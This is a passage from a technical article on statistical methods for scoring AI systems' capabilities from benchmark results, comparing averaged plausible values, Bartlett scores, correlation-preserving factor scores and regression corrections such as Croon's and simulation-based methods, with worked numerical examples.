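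Running even one coding benchmark helps a good deal, bringing the limit down from 1 to 0.77. Two benchmarks bring it to 0.73, and four to the 0.698 of the original example. The inflation can therefore vary within a single table. If a suite has many mathematics benchmarks and one or two for, say, persuasion, the averaged persuasion scores will depend heavily on the other capabilities and correlate with them more than they should. (Suites in which some systems have missing results raise further problems.)

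### Borrowing across 56 subjects

*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored AI systems with a method in which each capability's score relies heavily on data from the others. It shows how close joint scores can come to one another on real data, but it does not test averaging because it used no plausible values. The study analysed the answers of 4,272 language models to 13,232 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. It kept 56 subjects, with 91 to 1,534 questions each.

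Their method fits an item response model in each subject and estimates a general score alongside the 56 subject scores. It adds a penalty for each subject whose scores depart from the general ones. Setting the penalty to zero scores each subject separately, while an infinite penalty gives each system the same score in all 56 subjects. Xie and colleagues chose a value in between by cross-validation, checking how well the model predicted answers held out of the fitting at each candidate value.

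Before any modelling, the median correlation between the systems' percentages correct in two subjects was about 0.92 across all pairs of subjects. Among the joint scores, half the subjects correlated at 0.994 or more with the general score, so any two of those subjects must correlate at 0.977 or more with each other. Professional psychology, prehistory and clinical knowledge were practically identical to the general score. College mathematics was the main exception, with a correlation of 0.66.

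Part of this rise is legitimate, because measurement error lowers the correlations between percentages correct, so the true correlations should be somewhat above 0.92. But the penalty also pulls the subjects together, and its mathematical form can pull a subject all the way onto the general score. We can't tell from the scores alone how much each cause contributes, so these columns do not establish that knowledge of prehistory and clinical medicine are the same ability in language models.

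### Flattened profiles

Inflated correlations also make each system's abilities look more similar to one another than they are. In the example, the true difference between a system's mathematics and coding abilities has a variance across systems of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.80. Single joint draws reproduce this variance, but averaging five draws reduces it to 0.55, and it approaches 0.49 as the number of draws grows.

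The averages retain 86% of the variance in the sum of the two abilities, which reflects a system's overall level, but only 62% of the variance in their difference. This is because all eight benchmarks help to measure the sum, and large differences are unlikely under the model. When a system does much better in mathematics than in coding, the model treats a good part of the gap as error.

Averaging the draws makes lopsided systems look rarer than they are. In the example's population, about 26% of systems have abilities more than one unit apart (a unit is one standard deviation of either ability), but only 15% have averaged scores that far apart. For gaps of more than two units, the shares are 2.5% and 0.4%. A laboratory looking for systems that are unexpectedly strong in one dangerous capability could miss most of them if it applied a threshold based on the true distribution to the averaged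 scores.

Rescaling each column to a variance of 1 doesn't fix this, because the correlation stays at 0.698 and the variance of the difference rises only to 0.60. With cross-loadings of 0.2, as in the earlier variation, the difference between the unscaled averages has a variance of just 0.29, compared with the original 0.80. Separate scoring errs slightly the other way, making systems look more uneven than they are. The difference between its averages has a variance of 0.83, or 1.04 after rescaling.

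### Averaging before the analysis or after it

Survey researchers have long known about the loss of spread. Von Davier and colleagues demonstrated it with 4,000 simulated pupils, half from families of high socioeconomic status and half from families of low status. The two groups differed by about 1.4 in average mathematics ability. Each pupil answered 8, 16 or 24 questions, depending on the condition, and received five plausible values, drawn taking the pupil's group into account.

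They then compared the usual pooling, which analyses each set of draws separately and averages the results, with averaging each pupil's five draws before the analysis. Both methods give the same mean ability but different standard deviations.

| Questions per pupil | True standard deviation | Averaging after the analysis | Averaging before the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
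| 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The extremes moved inwards as well. With eight questions, the true 90th percentile was 1.305. The estimate was 1.271 when the averaging came after the analysis and 1.203 when it came before. Within the high-status group, the true standard deviation was 0.72. The estimate was 0.69 when the averaging came after the analysis and 0.56 when it came before.

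The simulation had only one ability, so it could not show what happens to correlations between abilities, but its means and standard deviations imply a correlation between ability and family status. With eight questions, that correlation is about 0.71 for the true abilities, 0.70 when each set of draws is analysed separately and the results are averaged, and 0.77 when the draws are averaged first. Averaging first raises the correlation for the same reason as with mathematics and coding. The model used family status to estimate each pupil's ability, and averaging the draws removed the noise that would have offset that influence.

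### The case for averaging

For a single system, the average of the draws is a better score than one draw. If the model is correct, the expected squared error of an average of M draws is (1 + 1/M) times the posterior variance. In the example, this is 0.370 for one draw, 0.222 for five and 0.194 for twenty, approaching the posterior variance of 0.185. No score computed from the same benchmark results has a lower expected squared error than the posterior mean. Von Davier and colleagues, who oppose averaging in surveys, accept that posterior means are optimal for individual pupils.

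The same holds for the gap between a system's capabilities. For the earlier system with posterior means of 1.05 in mathematics and 0.18 in coding, the gap is 1.44 in one sample draw and 0.07 in the other. The gap between the posterior means is 0.87. A developer deciding whether this system needs more training in coding should use that figure, because each averaged score is the best available guess about its own system, even though the averaged scores have too little spread as a set.

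Borrowing strength also improves accuracy where tests are short. Xie and colleagues simulated 100 systems tested in 18 subjects, with 50 to 100 questions in each. Estimating each subject separately gave substantially larger errors than their joint method, however similar the subjects were in the simulation. Giving each system a single score for all subjects worked about as well as the joint method when the subjects were very similar, but much worse when they were not.

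This accuracy is an average over the population, and the averaged scores are less accurate for unusual systems. Consider a coding specialist whose true ability is two standard deviations above average in coding and exactly average in mathematics. If it were tested repeatedly on equally good suites of benchmarks, its averaged scores would centre on 1.48 in coding and 0.25 in mathematics. Systems this lopsided are rare in the example's population, so these errors add little to the overall figure. But if a company builds coding specialists, the scores would consistently underrate its products in coding and overrate them in mathematics.

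## Scores built to keep the correlations

A laboratory may want one score per system on each capability, with the right correlations between capabilities. Psychometricians can meet both needs with *correlation-preserving scores*, the most accurate scores that have those correlations. The method is older than plausible values, but analysts can also apply it to averaged draws.

### Making the correlations a requirement

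Anderson and Rubin (1956), in *Inference in Factor Analysis*, started from least squares. For each test-taker, they looked for the ability levels whose predicted results are closest to the actual ones, giving less weight to tests with more error. These estimates are called *Bartlett scores*. In the running example, a system's Bartlett score for mathematics is 1.41 times its average result on the four mathematics benchmarks and doesn't depend on its coding results. The score is unbiased, meaning that its average over many equivalent suites would equal the system's true ability. But its variance is 1.25, while the variance of the ability is 1.

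Anderson and Rubin then added a constraint. Across all test-takers, the scores must have variance 1 and must not correlate with one another. The solution is

f = (Λ′Θ⁻¹SΘ⁻¹Λ)^(−1/2) Λ′Θ⁻¹x

where S is the covariance matrix of the observed results. The power 1/2 stands for the symmetric square root of a matrix, which gives the original matrix when multiplied by itself, and −1/2 stands for the inverse of that root.

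The statistics package SPSS offers Anderson-Rubin scores, but Oklahoma State University's *How are factor score estimates computed?* warns that they are appropriate only for models with uncorrelated factors. If an analyst used them for mathematics and coding abilities that correlate at 0.6, the two abilities would look unrelated.

Anderson and Rubin also stated the condition that the scores would have to meet for any other prescribed covariance matrix, but they took it no further. In 1981 the psychometrician Roderick McDonald published a solution for correlated factors. In the notation used here, the formula that Beauducel and colleagues give for it is

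ξ_c = N(N′Λ′Θ⁻¹ΣΘ⁻¹ΛN)^(−1/2) N′Λ′Θ⁻¹x, with NN′ = Φ

The matrix N expresses the correlated capabilities as mixtures of uncorrelated ones. The formula computes Anderson-Rubin scores for the uncorrelated capabilities and then combines them using N, so the final scores have exactly the correlations in Φ. Several matrices N satisfy NN′ = Φ, but they all give the same scores.

Scores can have the right correlations and still be bad. If someone swapped the headings of the mathematics and coding columns, or filled both with suitably correlated random numbers, the correlation would still be 0.6. The method therefore needs a second criterion, and there is no obvious one. Krijnen, Wansbeek and ten Berge (1996), in *Best linear predictors for factor scores*, proved that among all linear scores, one is the most accurate for every ability and every combination of abilities. They proved the same for unbiased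 linear scores. Among correlation-preserving scores, no single score is the most accurate for every ability and every combination.

McDonald's scores leave as little of the test results unexplained as possible, whereas Green's method minimises the errors in the estimated abilities. According to *Some new results on correlation-preserving factor scores prediction methods* (1999), a third criterion also gives McDonald's scores if every test has some error. Mori and Kurata (2013), in *Optimal Correlation Preserving Linear Predictors of Factor Scores in Factor Analysis*, derived the best scores under three more criteria. In the running example, McDonald's and Green's methods give the same scores because the two capabilities have equally good benchmarks.

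### Transforming averaged draws

In 2022, Beauducel and Hilger proposed a transformation that starts from the averaged plausible values. It needs only these averages and the model's estimate of the correlations, so an analyst can use it without the benchmark results. The earlier system, with averages of 1.05 in mathematics and 0.18 in coding after very many draws, can illustrate the three steps.

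1. Standardise the averages. The analyst divides each column by its standard deviation, which is 0.903 here. The system now has 1.16 and 0.20.
2. Remove the correlations. Let Cₚ be the correlation matrix of the standardised columns, which correlate at 0.698. Multiplying by Cₚ^(−1/2) makes the columns uncorrelated and gives the system 1.40 and −0.36. Its coding score is now negative, although it was exactly average on every coding benchmark, because an average coding result is low for a system this good at mathematics.
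3. Impose the model's correlations. Let C be the correlation matrix that the model estimates, with 0.6 between the two capabilities. Multiplying by C^(1/2) gives final scores of 1.21 and 0.10.

If P holds the standardised averages, the whole transformation is

P_C = C^(1/2) Cₚ^(−1/2) P

and the covariance matrix of the result is

C^(1/2) Cₚ^(−1/2) Cₚ Cₚ^(−1/2) C^(1/2) = C

Together, the last two steps set the new mathematics score to 1.06 times the standardised mathematics average minus 0.09 times the standardised coding average. Subtracting part of the coding average undoes some of the borrowing that inflated the correlation. Compared with the original averages, the gap between a system's two scores is 27% larger and their sum is about 8% larger.

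The next table compares the scores available in the example. A is a system's average result on the mathematics benchmarks, and B is its average result on the coding benchmarks.

| Score | Mathematics score | Correlation with coding score | Determinacy | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett | 1.41A | 0.480 | 0.894 | 0.250 |
| Average of very many draws | 1.05A + 0.18B | 0.698 | 0.903 | 0.185 |
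| Correlation-preserving | 1.21A + 0.10B | 0.600 | 0.901 | 0.198 |
| Single joint draw | 1.05A + 0.18B + noise | 0.600 | 0.815 | 0.370 |

The transformation lowers the correlation from 0.698 to the correct value, 0.600, and reduces determinacy only from 0.903 to 0.901. A single joint draw also has the correct correlation, but its squared error is nearly twice as large.

The method also works on averages of a few draws. With five draws in the example, determinacy falls from 0.883 to 0.881. Beauducel and Hilger point out that with very many draws, the averages are practically regression scores and the result is equivalent to McDonald's. An analyst who has the benchmark results and the fitted model can then compute the scores directly, without draws.

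The starting scores also matter little. In the example, the transformation produces the same final scores from joint averages, separate averages or Bartlett scores. But a laboratory that scored capabilities separately has no estimate of Φ to impose and would have to fit a joint model to get one.

### The example with 10,000 cases

Beauducel and Hilger demonstrated the method on one simulated data set with 10,000 cases. The data had three predictor factors, measured by 15 variables, and two outcome factors, measured by 10. They fitted a Bayesian model and compared its path coefficients, which are standardised regression slopes between factors, with the slopes from the two kinds of score.

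| Path | Model | Averaged draws | After the transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 to outcome 1 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.270 |
| Predictor 2 to outcome 1 | 0.000 | −0.079 | 0.000 |
| Predictor 3 to outcome 1 | 0.016 | 0.053 | 0.016 |
| Predictor 1 to outcome 2 | 0.000 | −0.038 | 0.000 |
| Predictor 2 to outcome 2 | 0.037 | 0.005 | 0.037 |
| Predictor 3 to outcome 2 | 0.447 | 0.549 | 0.447 |

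The averaged draws overstated the largest path by 23% and produced a small negative path where the model had none. The transformed scores necessarily reproduced all six paths to three decimals, because standardised slopes depend only on the correlations among the factors, which the transformation preserves.

The reported determinacies were 0.97 for each of the three predictor factors, both before and after. For the two outcome factors, they went from 0.97 to 0.99 and from 0.85 to 0.82. The rise to 0.99 is odd, since regression scores have the highest possible determinacy and the averages should be close to them. Beauducel and Hilger suggest it may be related to how the model predicts the outcome factors, and leave the question to further research.

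An error in their published code is a more likely cause. For the outcome factors, the code divides by the variance of the averaged draws, but the formula uses the standard deviation. The transformed scores have a variance of 1, so the error doesn't affect their figures. The published loadings imply a determinacy of about 0.99 for regression scores on the first outcome factor, so the averages probably had about the same determinacy to begin with.

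The example shows that the method works as designed, but it is an easy test. Its ten thousand cases are about two hundred times the size of many AI evaluation suites, and Beauducel and Hilger simulated no misfit between model and data. Even so, the fitted model had a posterior predictive p-value below 0.001, normally a sign of misfit. The slopes would have matched the model's whether or not the model was right.

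### The price in accuracy

Beauducel and colleagues' study of 672 population conditions measured both how much regression scores inflate correlations and the drawbacks of preventing this inflation. The true correlations averaged 0.30. The table gives means over 168 conditions for each size of the main loadings.

| Main loadings | Correlation, regression scores | Correlation, preserving scores | Determinacy, regression scores | Determinacy, preserving scores |
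|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

At loadings of 0.40, regression scores gain 0.01 in determinacy, but their correlations are 0.11 too high. McDonald's formula and the 2022 transformation did equally well to two decimal places.

The loss of determinacy is so small because regression scores have the maximum determinacy. Near a maximum, a small change in the weights hardly affects determinacy, but it can change the correlation between two scores a good deal.

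The correlations in these conditions went no higher than 0.6, and AI capabilities may well correlate more strongly. If mathematics and coding correlated at 0.9 in the running example, averages of very many draws would correlate at 0.967. Adjusting the scores to correlate at 0.9 would still lower determinacy only slightly, from 0.924 to 0.920.

Beauducel and colleagues found much the same in real data. They used answers from 242 primary school children to five questions about gender roles in the family, asked three times at six-month intervals. The model had one factor for each occasion, and these factors correlated at 0.69 to 0.84. Regression scores raised the correlations by about 0.10 on average. Correlation-preserving scores avoided this, and their determinacy was about 0.01 lower, for example 0.84 instead of 0.85 on the first occasion.

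### The result repeats the assumption

The third step makes the scores match whatever correlation matrix the analyst supplies, so a correlation of 0.6 between preserving scores is not evidence that the capabilities correlate at 0.6. If the model's estimate of the correlation is wrong, the correlation between the scores will be wrong by the same amount.

High determinacy does not show that the imposed correlation is correct either, because each system's scores can be nearly as accurate as possible while the correlation between the columns is badly wrong. If the analyst in the example imposed a correlation of 0.8 in the third step and got everything else right, the scores would correlate at exactly 0.8, and their true determinacy would be 0.900, compared with 0.901 for the correct value. Even if the analyst imposed −0.2, the determinacy would still be 0.80.

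Beauducel and colleagues ran a second simulation in which an analyst has to estimate the correlations from a sample. They drew 1,000 samples in each of 324 conditions, with 300, 600 or 900 cases per sample. They ran a factor analysis on each sample and rotated the factors towards the true pattern of loadings, which a real analyst would not know. The true factor correlations were 0, 0.3 or 0.5, with an average of 0.27.

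| Main loadings | True correlation | Regression scores | Preserving scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The factor analysis underestimated the correlations, especially when loadings were weak, and the correlation-preserving scores reproduced those underestimates. At loadings of 0.40, the regression scores gave the right correlations on average, because their upward bias canceled the underestimate.

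Beauducel and colleagues judge the regression scores against each sample's estimated correlations, and by that measure the scores are biased upwards by 0.09 in the first row. Against the true correlations, the preserving scores are instead biased downwards by 0.09. The regression scores do better there because their upward bias offsets the error in the estimated correlations. An analyst can't rely on this, and at loadings of 0.60 the preserving scores were closer to the true correlations. But the comparison with the true correlations matters for AI, where suites often have fewer than 300 systems and the estimate of Φ may be poor.

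The transformation also adds no information, since each new column is a mixture of the old ones and anyone who knows the weights can reverse it. The forum discussion *R-squared attenuation correction in factor score regression* (Pereira and Rigdon, 2025) contains a simple example. Pereira wanted to correct an R², the share of variance that a regression explains, for measurement error in the factor scores. Rigdon recommended a software option that makes scores match the factor covariance matrix. Pereira tried it, and R² did not change. The posted model had one factor, so the option could only shift and rescale a single column, which never affects R².

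The transformation also does not correct correlations with variables outside the model. If the logarithm of training compute correlates at 0.7 with both abilities in the example, it correlates at 0.65 with the correlation-preserving scores. Its correlation with the averages is slightly closer to 0.7, at 0.67.

### Mixed scores and individual systems

A correlation-preserving score for mathematics also depends partly on the coding benchmarks. In the example, the score gives them a weight of 0.10, so a system that does well on them for reasons specific to those benchmarks still gets a higher mathematics score.

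Each kind of score meets one of the three usual criteria. As Beauducel (2015) explains in *A Schmid-Leiman based transformation resulting in perfect inter-correlations*, regression scores correlate most highly with the factor they estimate, Bartlett scores avoid contamination from the other factors, and correlation-preserving scores have the same correlations as the factors. One set of scores can meet all three criteria if the model has a single factor, or if the factors are uncorrelated and the loadings meet a further condition. When capabilities are correlated, an analyst generally has to choose among the criteria.

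In the example, the preserving mathematics score is contaminated by coding ability. It correlates at 0.587 with true coding ability, while a score of the same determinacy that measured only mathematics would correlate at 0.54, because the two abilities are related. The averaged draws are more contaminated, with a correlation of 0.63. The preserving scores therefore fall between the Bartlett scores and the averages, and any objection to mixing applies more strongly to the averages.

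This middle position helps with unusual systems. For the coding specialist, whose true abilities are 2 in coding and 0 in mathematics, the averaged draws would centre on 1.48 and 0.25. The correlation-preserving scores would centre on 1.71 and 0.15, which is closer to the truth on both abilities.

For a typical decision about one system, though, the averages are still better. For the system with averages of 1.05 and 0.18, the preserving scores put the gap between mathematics and coding at 1.11, but the best estimate is 0.87. The preserving scores widen the gaps of all systems so that the spread across the population is correct, which overstates the expected gap for any particular set of benchmark results.

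The wider gaps restore the share of lopsided systems, those with scores more than one unit apart, to its true value of 26%. But in this example the transformation multiplies every gap by the same factor, so ranking systems by the size of the gap would give the same order before and after. With a fixed threshold, the transformed scores would identify more of the truly lopsided systems but also wrongly flag more of the others.

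### An ability with no tests of its own

The transformation fails when two columns hold the same information. For the new systems that took no coding benchmarks, the correlation between the averaged columns approaches 1 as the number of draws grows. At a correlation of 1, the matrix Cₚ has no inverse, so the second step is impossible.

With a finite number of draws, the transformation can be computed, which may be worse than if the calculation failed. Averages of twenty draws correlate at 0.95 for these systems. To lower this to 0.6, the transformation has to magnify the small remaining difference between the columns, which comes from the random number generator. About 35% of the variance of the new coding scores would be random noise. Their correlation with true coding ability would fall from 0.51 to 0.43, and the mathematics scores' correlation with true mathematics ability would fall from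 0.89 to 0.85.

The table would look normal, with two columns that correlate at 0.6. An analyst can detect the problem by first checking the correlations among the averages. If any are close to 1 while the model's estimate is much lower, the benchmarks don't separate the capabilities well enough for the transformation to help.

### Releasing scores without the model

Rosseel, who developed the R package lavaan for fitting latent variable models, was asked about another program whose factor scores reproduce the model's covariances. Rosseel (2016) replied, "That does not make them 'better', or more useful." lavaan's *lavPredict* function, which computes factor scores, can transform them to reproduce the covariances, but does not do so by default.

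For an analyst who has the fitted model, this scepticism seems right, since the model already contains the estimate of Φ.

Correlation-preserving scores are useful because other people often receive the scores without the statistical model. In the example, readers who correlate the columns of a laboratory's published capability profiles would get about 0.70 if the profiles contain averaged joint draws, and the laboratory's own estimate of 0.6 if they contain preserving scores. Beauducel and colleagues similarly would prefer regression scores for an immediate decision about an individual and preserving scores for further analyses.

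A laboratory that releases correlation-preserving scores should say that it imposed the correlations and publish its estimate of Φ with the margin of error, because readers can't recover that margin from the table of scores. With 50 systems, a reader who treated the scores as measured abilities would put the standard error of the correlation at about 0.09 instead of 0.13.

The match also holds only for the full set of systems used in the transformation. Among one developer's systems, the scores may have a different correlation, which need not be the correct one for that group. When the laboratory adds a new system, it can score that system with the old weights, which makes the match approximate, or repeat the transformation on the larger table, which changes the published scores of all the earlier systems.

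## Predicting one capability from another

In the running example, coding ability rises by 0.6 units on average for each unit of mathematics ability, and mathematics explains 36% of the variance in coding. The same regression on joint averages of very many draws gives a slope of 0.698 and explains 49% of the variance. The averages make coding look more predictable than it is, because the mathematics score is partly based on the coding benchmarks.

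Averages from separate scoring err the other way, with a slope of 0.48 and 23% of the variance.

### A different score for each side

*Two-stage Estimation of Latent Variable Regression Models* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that Skrondal and Laake published in 2001. It uses regression scores for the predictor and Bartlett scores for the outcome, and it needs no correction afterwards. The analyst must score the two separately. The next table compares this pairing with other pairings of separately computed scores in the example.

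| Mathematics score (predictor) | Coding score (outcome) | Slope | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Regression | 0.480 | 23% |
| Bartlett | Bartlett | 0.480 | 23% |
| Bartlett | Regression | 0.384 | 23% |
| Regression | Bartlett | 0.600 | 23% |

The two kinds of score differ here only in scale. A system's Bartlett score is its separate regression score divided by the reliability, 0.8. The scale is what matters for a slope, and a short derivation shows why this pairing gets it right. Let r be the regression score for mathematics and b the Bartlett score for coding, and write the true relation as

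ξ₂ = βξ₁ + ζ

where ζ is the part of coding ability unrelated to mathematics. Because r is a posterior mean, its error ξ₁ − r is uncorrelated with r, so Cov(r, ξ₁) = Var(r). The Bartlett score equals ξ₂ plus noise that has nothing to do with the mathematics benchmarks. Therefore

Cov(r, b) = βCov(r, ξ₁) = βVar(r)

and dividing by Var(r) leaves β. In the example this is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6.

*Factor Score Regression With Social Relations Model Components*, a study of perceived support in families, gives the predictor half of this argument in matrix form and warns that regression scores give biased slopes in any other role. The argument also explains why regression scores did well when Andersson and Yang-Wallentin used them to predict observed outcomes. An observed outcome has no scoring error, so only the predictor half applies. If an outside task has a true slope of 0.7 on mathematics, using the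 separate regression score as the predictor gives a slope of 0.7. Standardising that score, which is equivalent to correlation preservation when there is only one factor, lowers the slope to 0.63.

The remedy fails if the analyst takes the predictor from a joint model. The joint mathematics score is based partly on coding results, so it shares errors with the Bartlett score for coding, and the slope comes out at 0.74. Averaging too few draws causes a smaller problem, because the leftover noise reduces the slope to 0.57 with five separate draws per system and to 0.59 with twenty.

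An analyst with several predictors should score them jointly, but without the outcome. Suppose that science ability depends on mathematics with a slope of 0.6 and, once mathematics is known, not at all on coding. Separate regression scores for mathematics and coding would give slopes of 0.56 and 0.09. The spurious coding slope appears because the mathematics score is imperfect and the coding score carries some of the information about mathematics that it lacks. Scoring the two predictors jointly gives slopes of 0.6 and 0.

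The table also shows that the method can't correct the variance explained, which stays at 23% for every pairing because rescaling a column doesn't remove its noise. With one predictor and standardised capabilities, the analyst can square the slope to get the correct value of 36%, but the R² in the software's output will be too low.

### Repairing the regression instead of the scores

A laboratory that followed Skrondal and Laake would have to publish two scores for every capability, one for readers who use the capability as a predictor and one for readers who use it as an outcome. Liu and colleagues call this impractical and potentially confusing. Several other methods require only one set of scores, or none.

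Single joint draws can be used unchanged. The analyst runs the regression on each set and pools the slopes by Rubin's rule, which gives 0.6 and 36% in the example, apart from sampling error.

A correction published by Croon in 2002 leaves the scores alone and repairs their covariance matrix. If each score is a weighted sum of benchmark results, the scores' covariance matrix is

C = KΦK′ + E

where K describes how strongly the scores respond to the capabilities, and E is the covariance that benchmark errors add. The measurement model supplies K and E, so the analyst can solve for Φ:

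Φ = K⁻¹(C − E)K′⁻¹

Even plain averages of the benchmarks work. In the example, each average has variance 0.625, of which 0.125 is error, and rises by 0.707 for each unit of its capability. The corrected variance is (0.625 − 0.125)/0.5 = 1, and the corrected covariance is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The regression then uses these corrected values.

Hayes and Usami (2020), in *Factor Score Regression in Connected Measurement Models Containing Cross-Loadings*, note that Croon derived the correction for models in which each test measures one factor and errors are independent. They had already extended it to correlated errors. The assumption of independent errors matters for AI. If a feature shared by the mathematics and coding benchmarks made the errors of the two averages covary by just 0.05, the uncorrected covariance would be 0.35 and Croon's original formula would return 0.70.

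Regression on correlation-preserving scores also returns the model's slopes. *Consistent Factor Score Regression* (Bogaert, Loh and Rosseel, 2026) compared this method with other kinds of factor score regression and with structural equation models, which estimate the measurements and the regression together. The simulations measured bias, efficiency, false positives and how often the software reached a solution. Correlation-preserving scores did better than the usual scores without correction, and Bogaert and colleagues encourage researchers to use them as an alternative to structural equation models. In a case as simple as the example, though, the estimate of Φ needed to build the scores already gives the slope.

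Liu and colleagues propose correcting the slope by simulation. Suppose a researcher regresses Bartlett scores on Bartlett scores and gets a slope of 0.48. A computer then tries a value for the true slope, say 0.5, simulates a complete set of benchmark results from the model, and runs the same faulty regression on them. The result is about 0.40, which is below 0.48, so the computer tries a higher value and simulates again. The values settle near 0.6, the true slope at which the faulty regression gives 0.48 on average. In their studies, the computer did this 1,000 times, with steadily smaller adjustments, and averaged the later values.

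The researcher needs only a program that simulates data and one that computes the uncorrected estimate. The correction works with any kind of score, as long as the uncorrected slope changes when the true slope does. If it changes only a little, the correction magnifies sampling noise. In the example, the uncorrected slope changes by 0.8 for each unit of the true slope, so the corrected slope's standard error is about 25% larger than the uncorrected slope's. At a reliability of 0.5, it would be twice as large as the uncorrected slope's.

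### How much the corrections help

Liu and colleagues first tested their method on a setup close to the running example. One ability predicted another with a slope of 0.6 and explained 36% of its variance. Each ability had five measures and accounted for between 30% and 70% of the variance in each one. They simulated 500 data sets at each of three sample sizes. The table gives the results for 100 cases, the sample size closest to that of an AI evaluation suite.

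| Method | Error in slope | Error in unexplained variance | Standard error of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averages | −19% | +48% | 0.09 |
| Bartlett scores for both | −14% | +36% | 0.10 |
| Regression scores for both | −15% | +1% | 0.08 |
| Skrondal and Laake | −1% | +36% | 0.11 |
| Bartlett scores, corrected by simulation | 0% | +4% | 0.12 |
| One model for everything | +2% | −1% | 0.12 |

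With 500 cases, the uncorrected slopes were still 15% to 19% too low, so more systems would not remove the bias. The error for regression scores in the third column is small by coincidence. These scores vary less than the abilities do, which offsets the variance that the shrunken slope leaves unexplained.

Correction is about as precise as fitting one model for everything, since both give a standard error of 0.12. The uncorrected estimates have smaller standard errors but are biased. All the simulations used at least 100 cases, and Liu and colleagues leave performance in small samples as an open question. Suites of 50 systems are smaller than any sample they tested.

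The second simulation added an interaction, in which the effect of one ability depends on the level of another. With 500 cases, uncorrected Bartlett scores understated the interaction by 33% and one of the main effects by 13%. A laboratory might look for an interaction if it suspected that coding skill helps with some dangerous task only in systems that also have enough knowledge of biology, and it could easily miss the interaction if it used uncorrected scores.

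Liu and colleagues report that the correlation between two sets of uncorrected Bartlett scores in that simulation was within about 1% of the true 0.3. But at the reliability their settings imply, about 0.83, it should have been near 0.25. The figure is probably for the covariance, which Bartlett scores do preserve.

Measurement error in one ability also distorts the estimated effects of other variables, even those measured perfectly. *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* (2026) derives the size of this bias for an observed variable when the abilities serve as controls, and applies Croon's correction to it. Suppose that success at a task depends on coding ability with a slope of 0.5 and, given coding ability, does not depend on training compute. Compute correlates 0.7 with coding ability, and the Bartlett coding score has a reliability of 0.8. The formula then gives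 compute a slope of 0.12 in a regression on both. If compute correlated 0.9 with coding ability, its slope would be 0.26 at the same reliability, so high reliability does not guarantee a small bias.

### Right-or-wrong questions

Most of these methods come from the linear factor model, and not all of them work with item response models. Single plausible values do, because the argument for them doesn't assume linearity. Croon's formula and McDonald's preserving scores need a linear measurement model, which an analyst can justify by treating each benchmark's percentage correct as one measurement.

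Liu and colleagues cite work by Lu and Thomas showing that Skrondal and Laake's method can in principle be extended to item response models. But the method needs an outcome score that is unbiased at every level of ability, and these models typically have none. For example, a system that answers every question correctly has no finite maximum likelihood score. The bias shrinks as the number of questions grows, so it should matter less on a benchmark with a thousand questions of varied difficulty than on a school test.

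The simulation-based correction carries over directly, since a computer can simulate right and wrong answers as easily as continuous scores. In the third study by Liu and colleagues, four abilities predicted a fifth, and each ability had eight right-or-wrong questions. The four predictors correlated at 0.3. With 1,000 cases, posterior means from separate models underestimated those correlations by a third. They also compressed the slopes:

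| True slope | Uncorrected | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | −1% |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | −1% |

The weakest predictor gained because it correlates with the stronger ones and picks up the part of their effect that their scores miss. The scores still put the four predictors in the right order here, but make them look much more alike than they are.

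Another method is to split the questions in half, score each half separately, and use one score as an instrument for the other, so that the slope comes only from variation the two halves share. In the example, suppose the predictor is the average of two mathematics benchmarks, on the scale of a Bartlett score. Regressing the coding score on it gives a slope of 0.4. The other two mathematics benchmarks, which serve as the instrument, have a covariance of 0.6 with the coding score and 1 with the predictor. Dividing the first by the second gives the true slope, 0.6. This works only if the errors in the two halves are independent.

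*Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) examined this method with up to eight correlated abilities, eight measures of each and ten observed variables. Its main simulation used right-or-wrong answers. Without correction, the slopes for both the abilities and the observed variables remained biased.

A researcher can also estimate the questions' parameters first, hold them fixed, and fit the regression to the original answers. Liu and colleagues consider this method completely general, but nearly as demanding as estimating the parameters and the regression together. The method also requires the original answers, which a published table of scores does not include.

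### One new system, tested on one capability

A developer who has tested a new model only in mathematics has a different problem. The population slope is an input now, and the developer wants the best guess about this model's coding ability. In the normal model that guess is

E(ξ₂ | mathematics results) = φm₁

where m₁ is the posterior mean for mathematics. If m₁ is 1.2, the predicted coding ability is 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. The variance of the error has two parts:

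(1 − φ²) + φ²V₁ = 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.712

Here V₁ is the posterior variance of mathematics from its own four benchmarks. The standard deviation is 0.84, so a 95% interval for the model's coding ability runs from −0.93 to 2.37. The developer can be about 80% sure that the model is better than average at coding, but can't say much more.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the first part, which no amount of mathematics testing can reduce. Perfect knowledge of the model's mathematical ability would lower the standard deviation only from 0.84 to 0.80, while a single coding benchmark would lower it to 0.64. Unless two capabilities correlate very strongly, one direct test of a capability reduces uncertainty about it more than any number of tests of the other.

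The correlation φ is itself an estimate, with a standard error of 0.13 for 50 systems, as found earlier. This error adds an uncertainty of 0.16 to this prediction, which hardly matters next to 0.84. It adds 0.39 for a model three standard deviations above average in mathematics, as new frontier models tend to be.

Averaged draws are the right scores to use here. Averaging only twenty draws leaves some noise, which raises the error variance by about half a percent. The same model's Bartlett score would be 1.5, and the prediction from it would be 0.9, which is too high.

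The predictions also don't need to have the right correlations or the right spread. When a batch of models is tested only in mathematics, their predicted coding scores correlate perfectly with their mathematics scores, as described earlier. This would ruin an analysis of the population, but each prediction is still the best available for its model. Stretching the predictions until their variance was 1 would change a prediction of 0.72 to 1.34 and raise the average error variance from 0.712 to 0.927.

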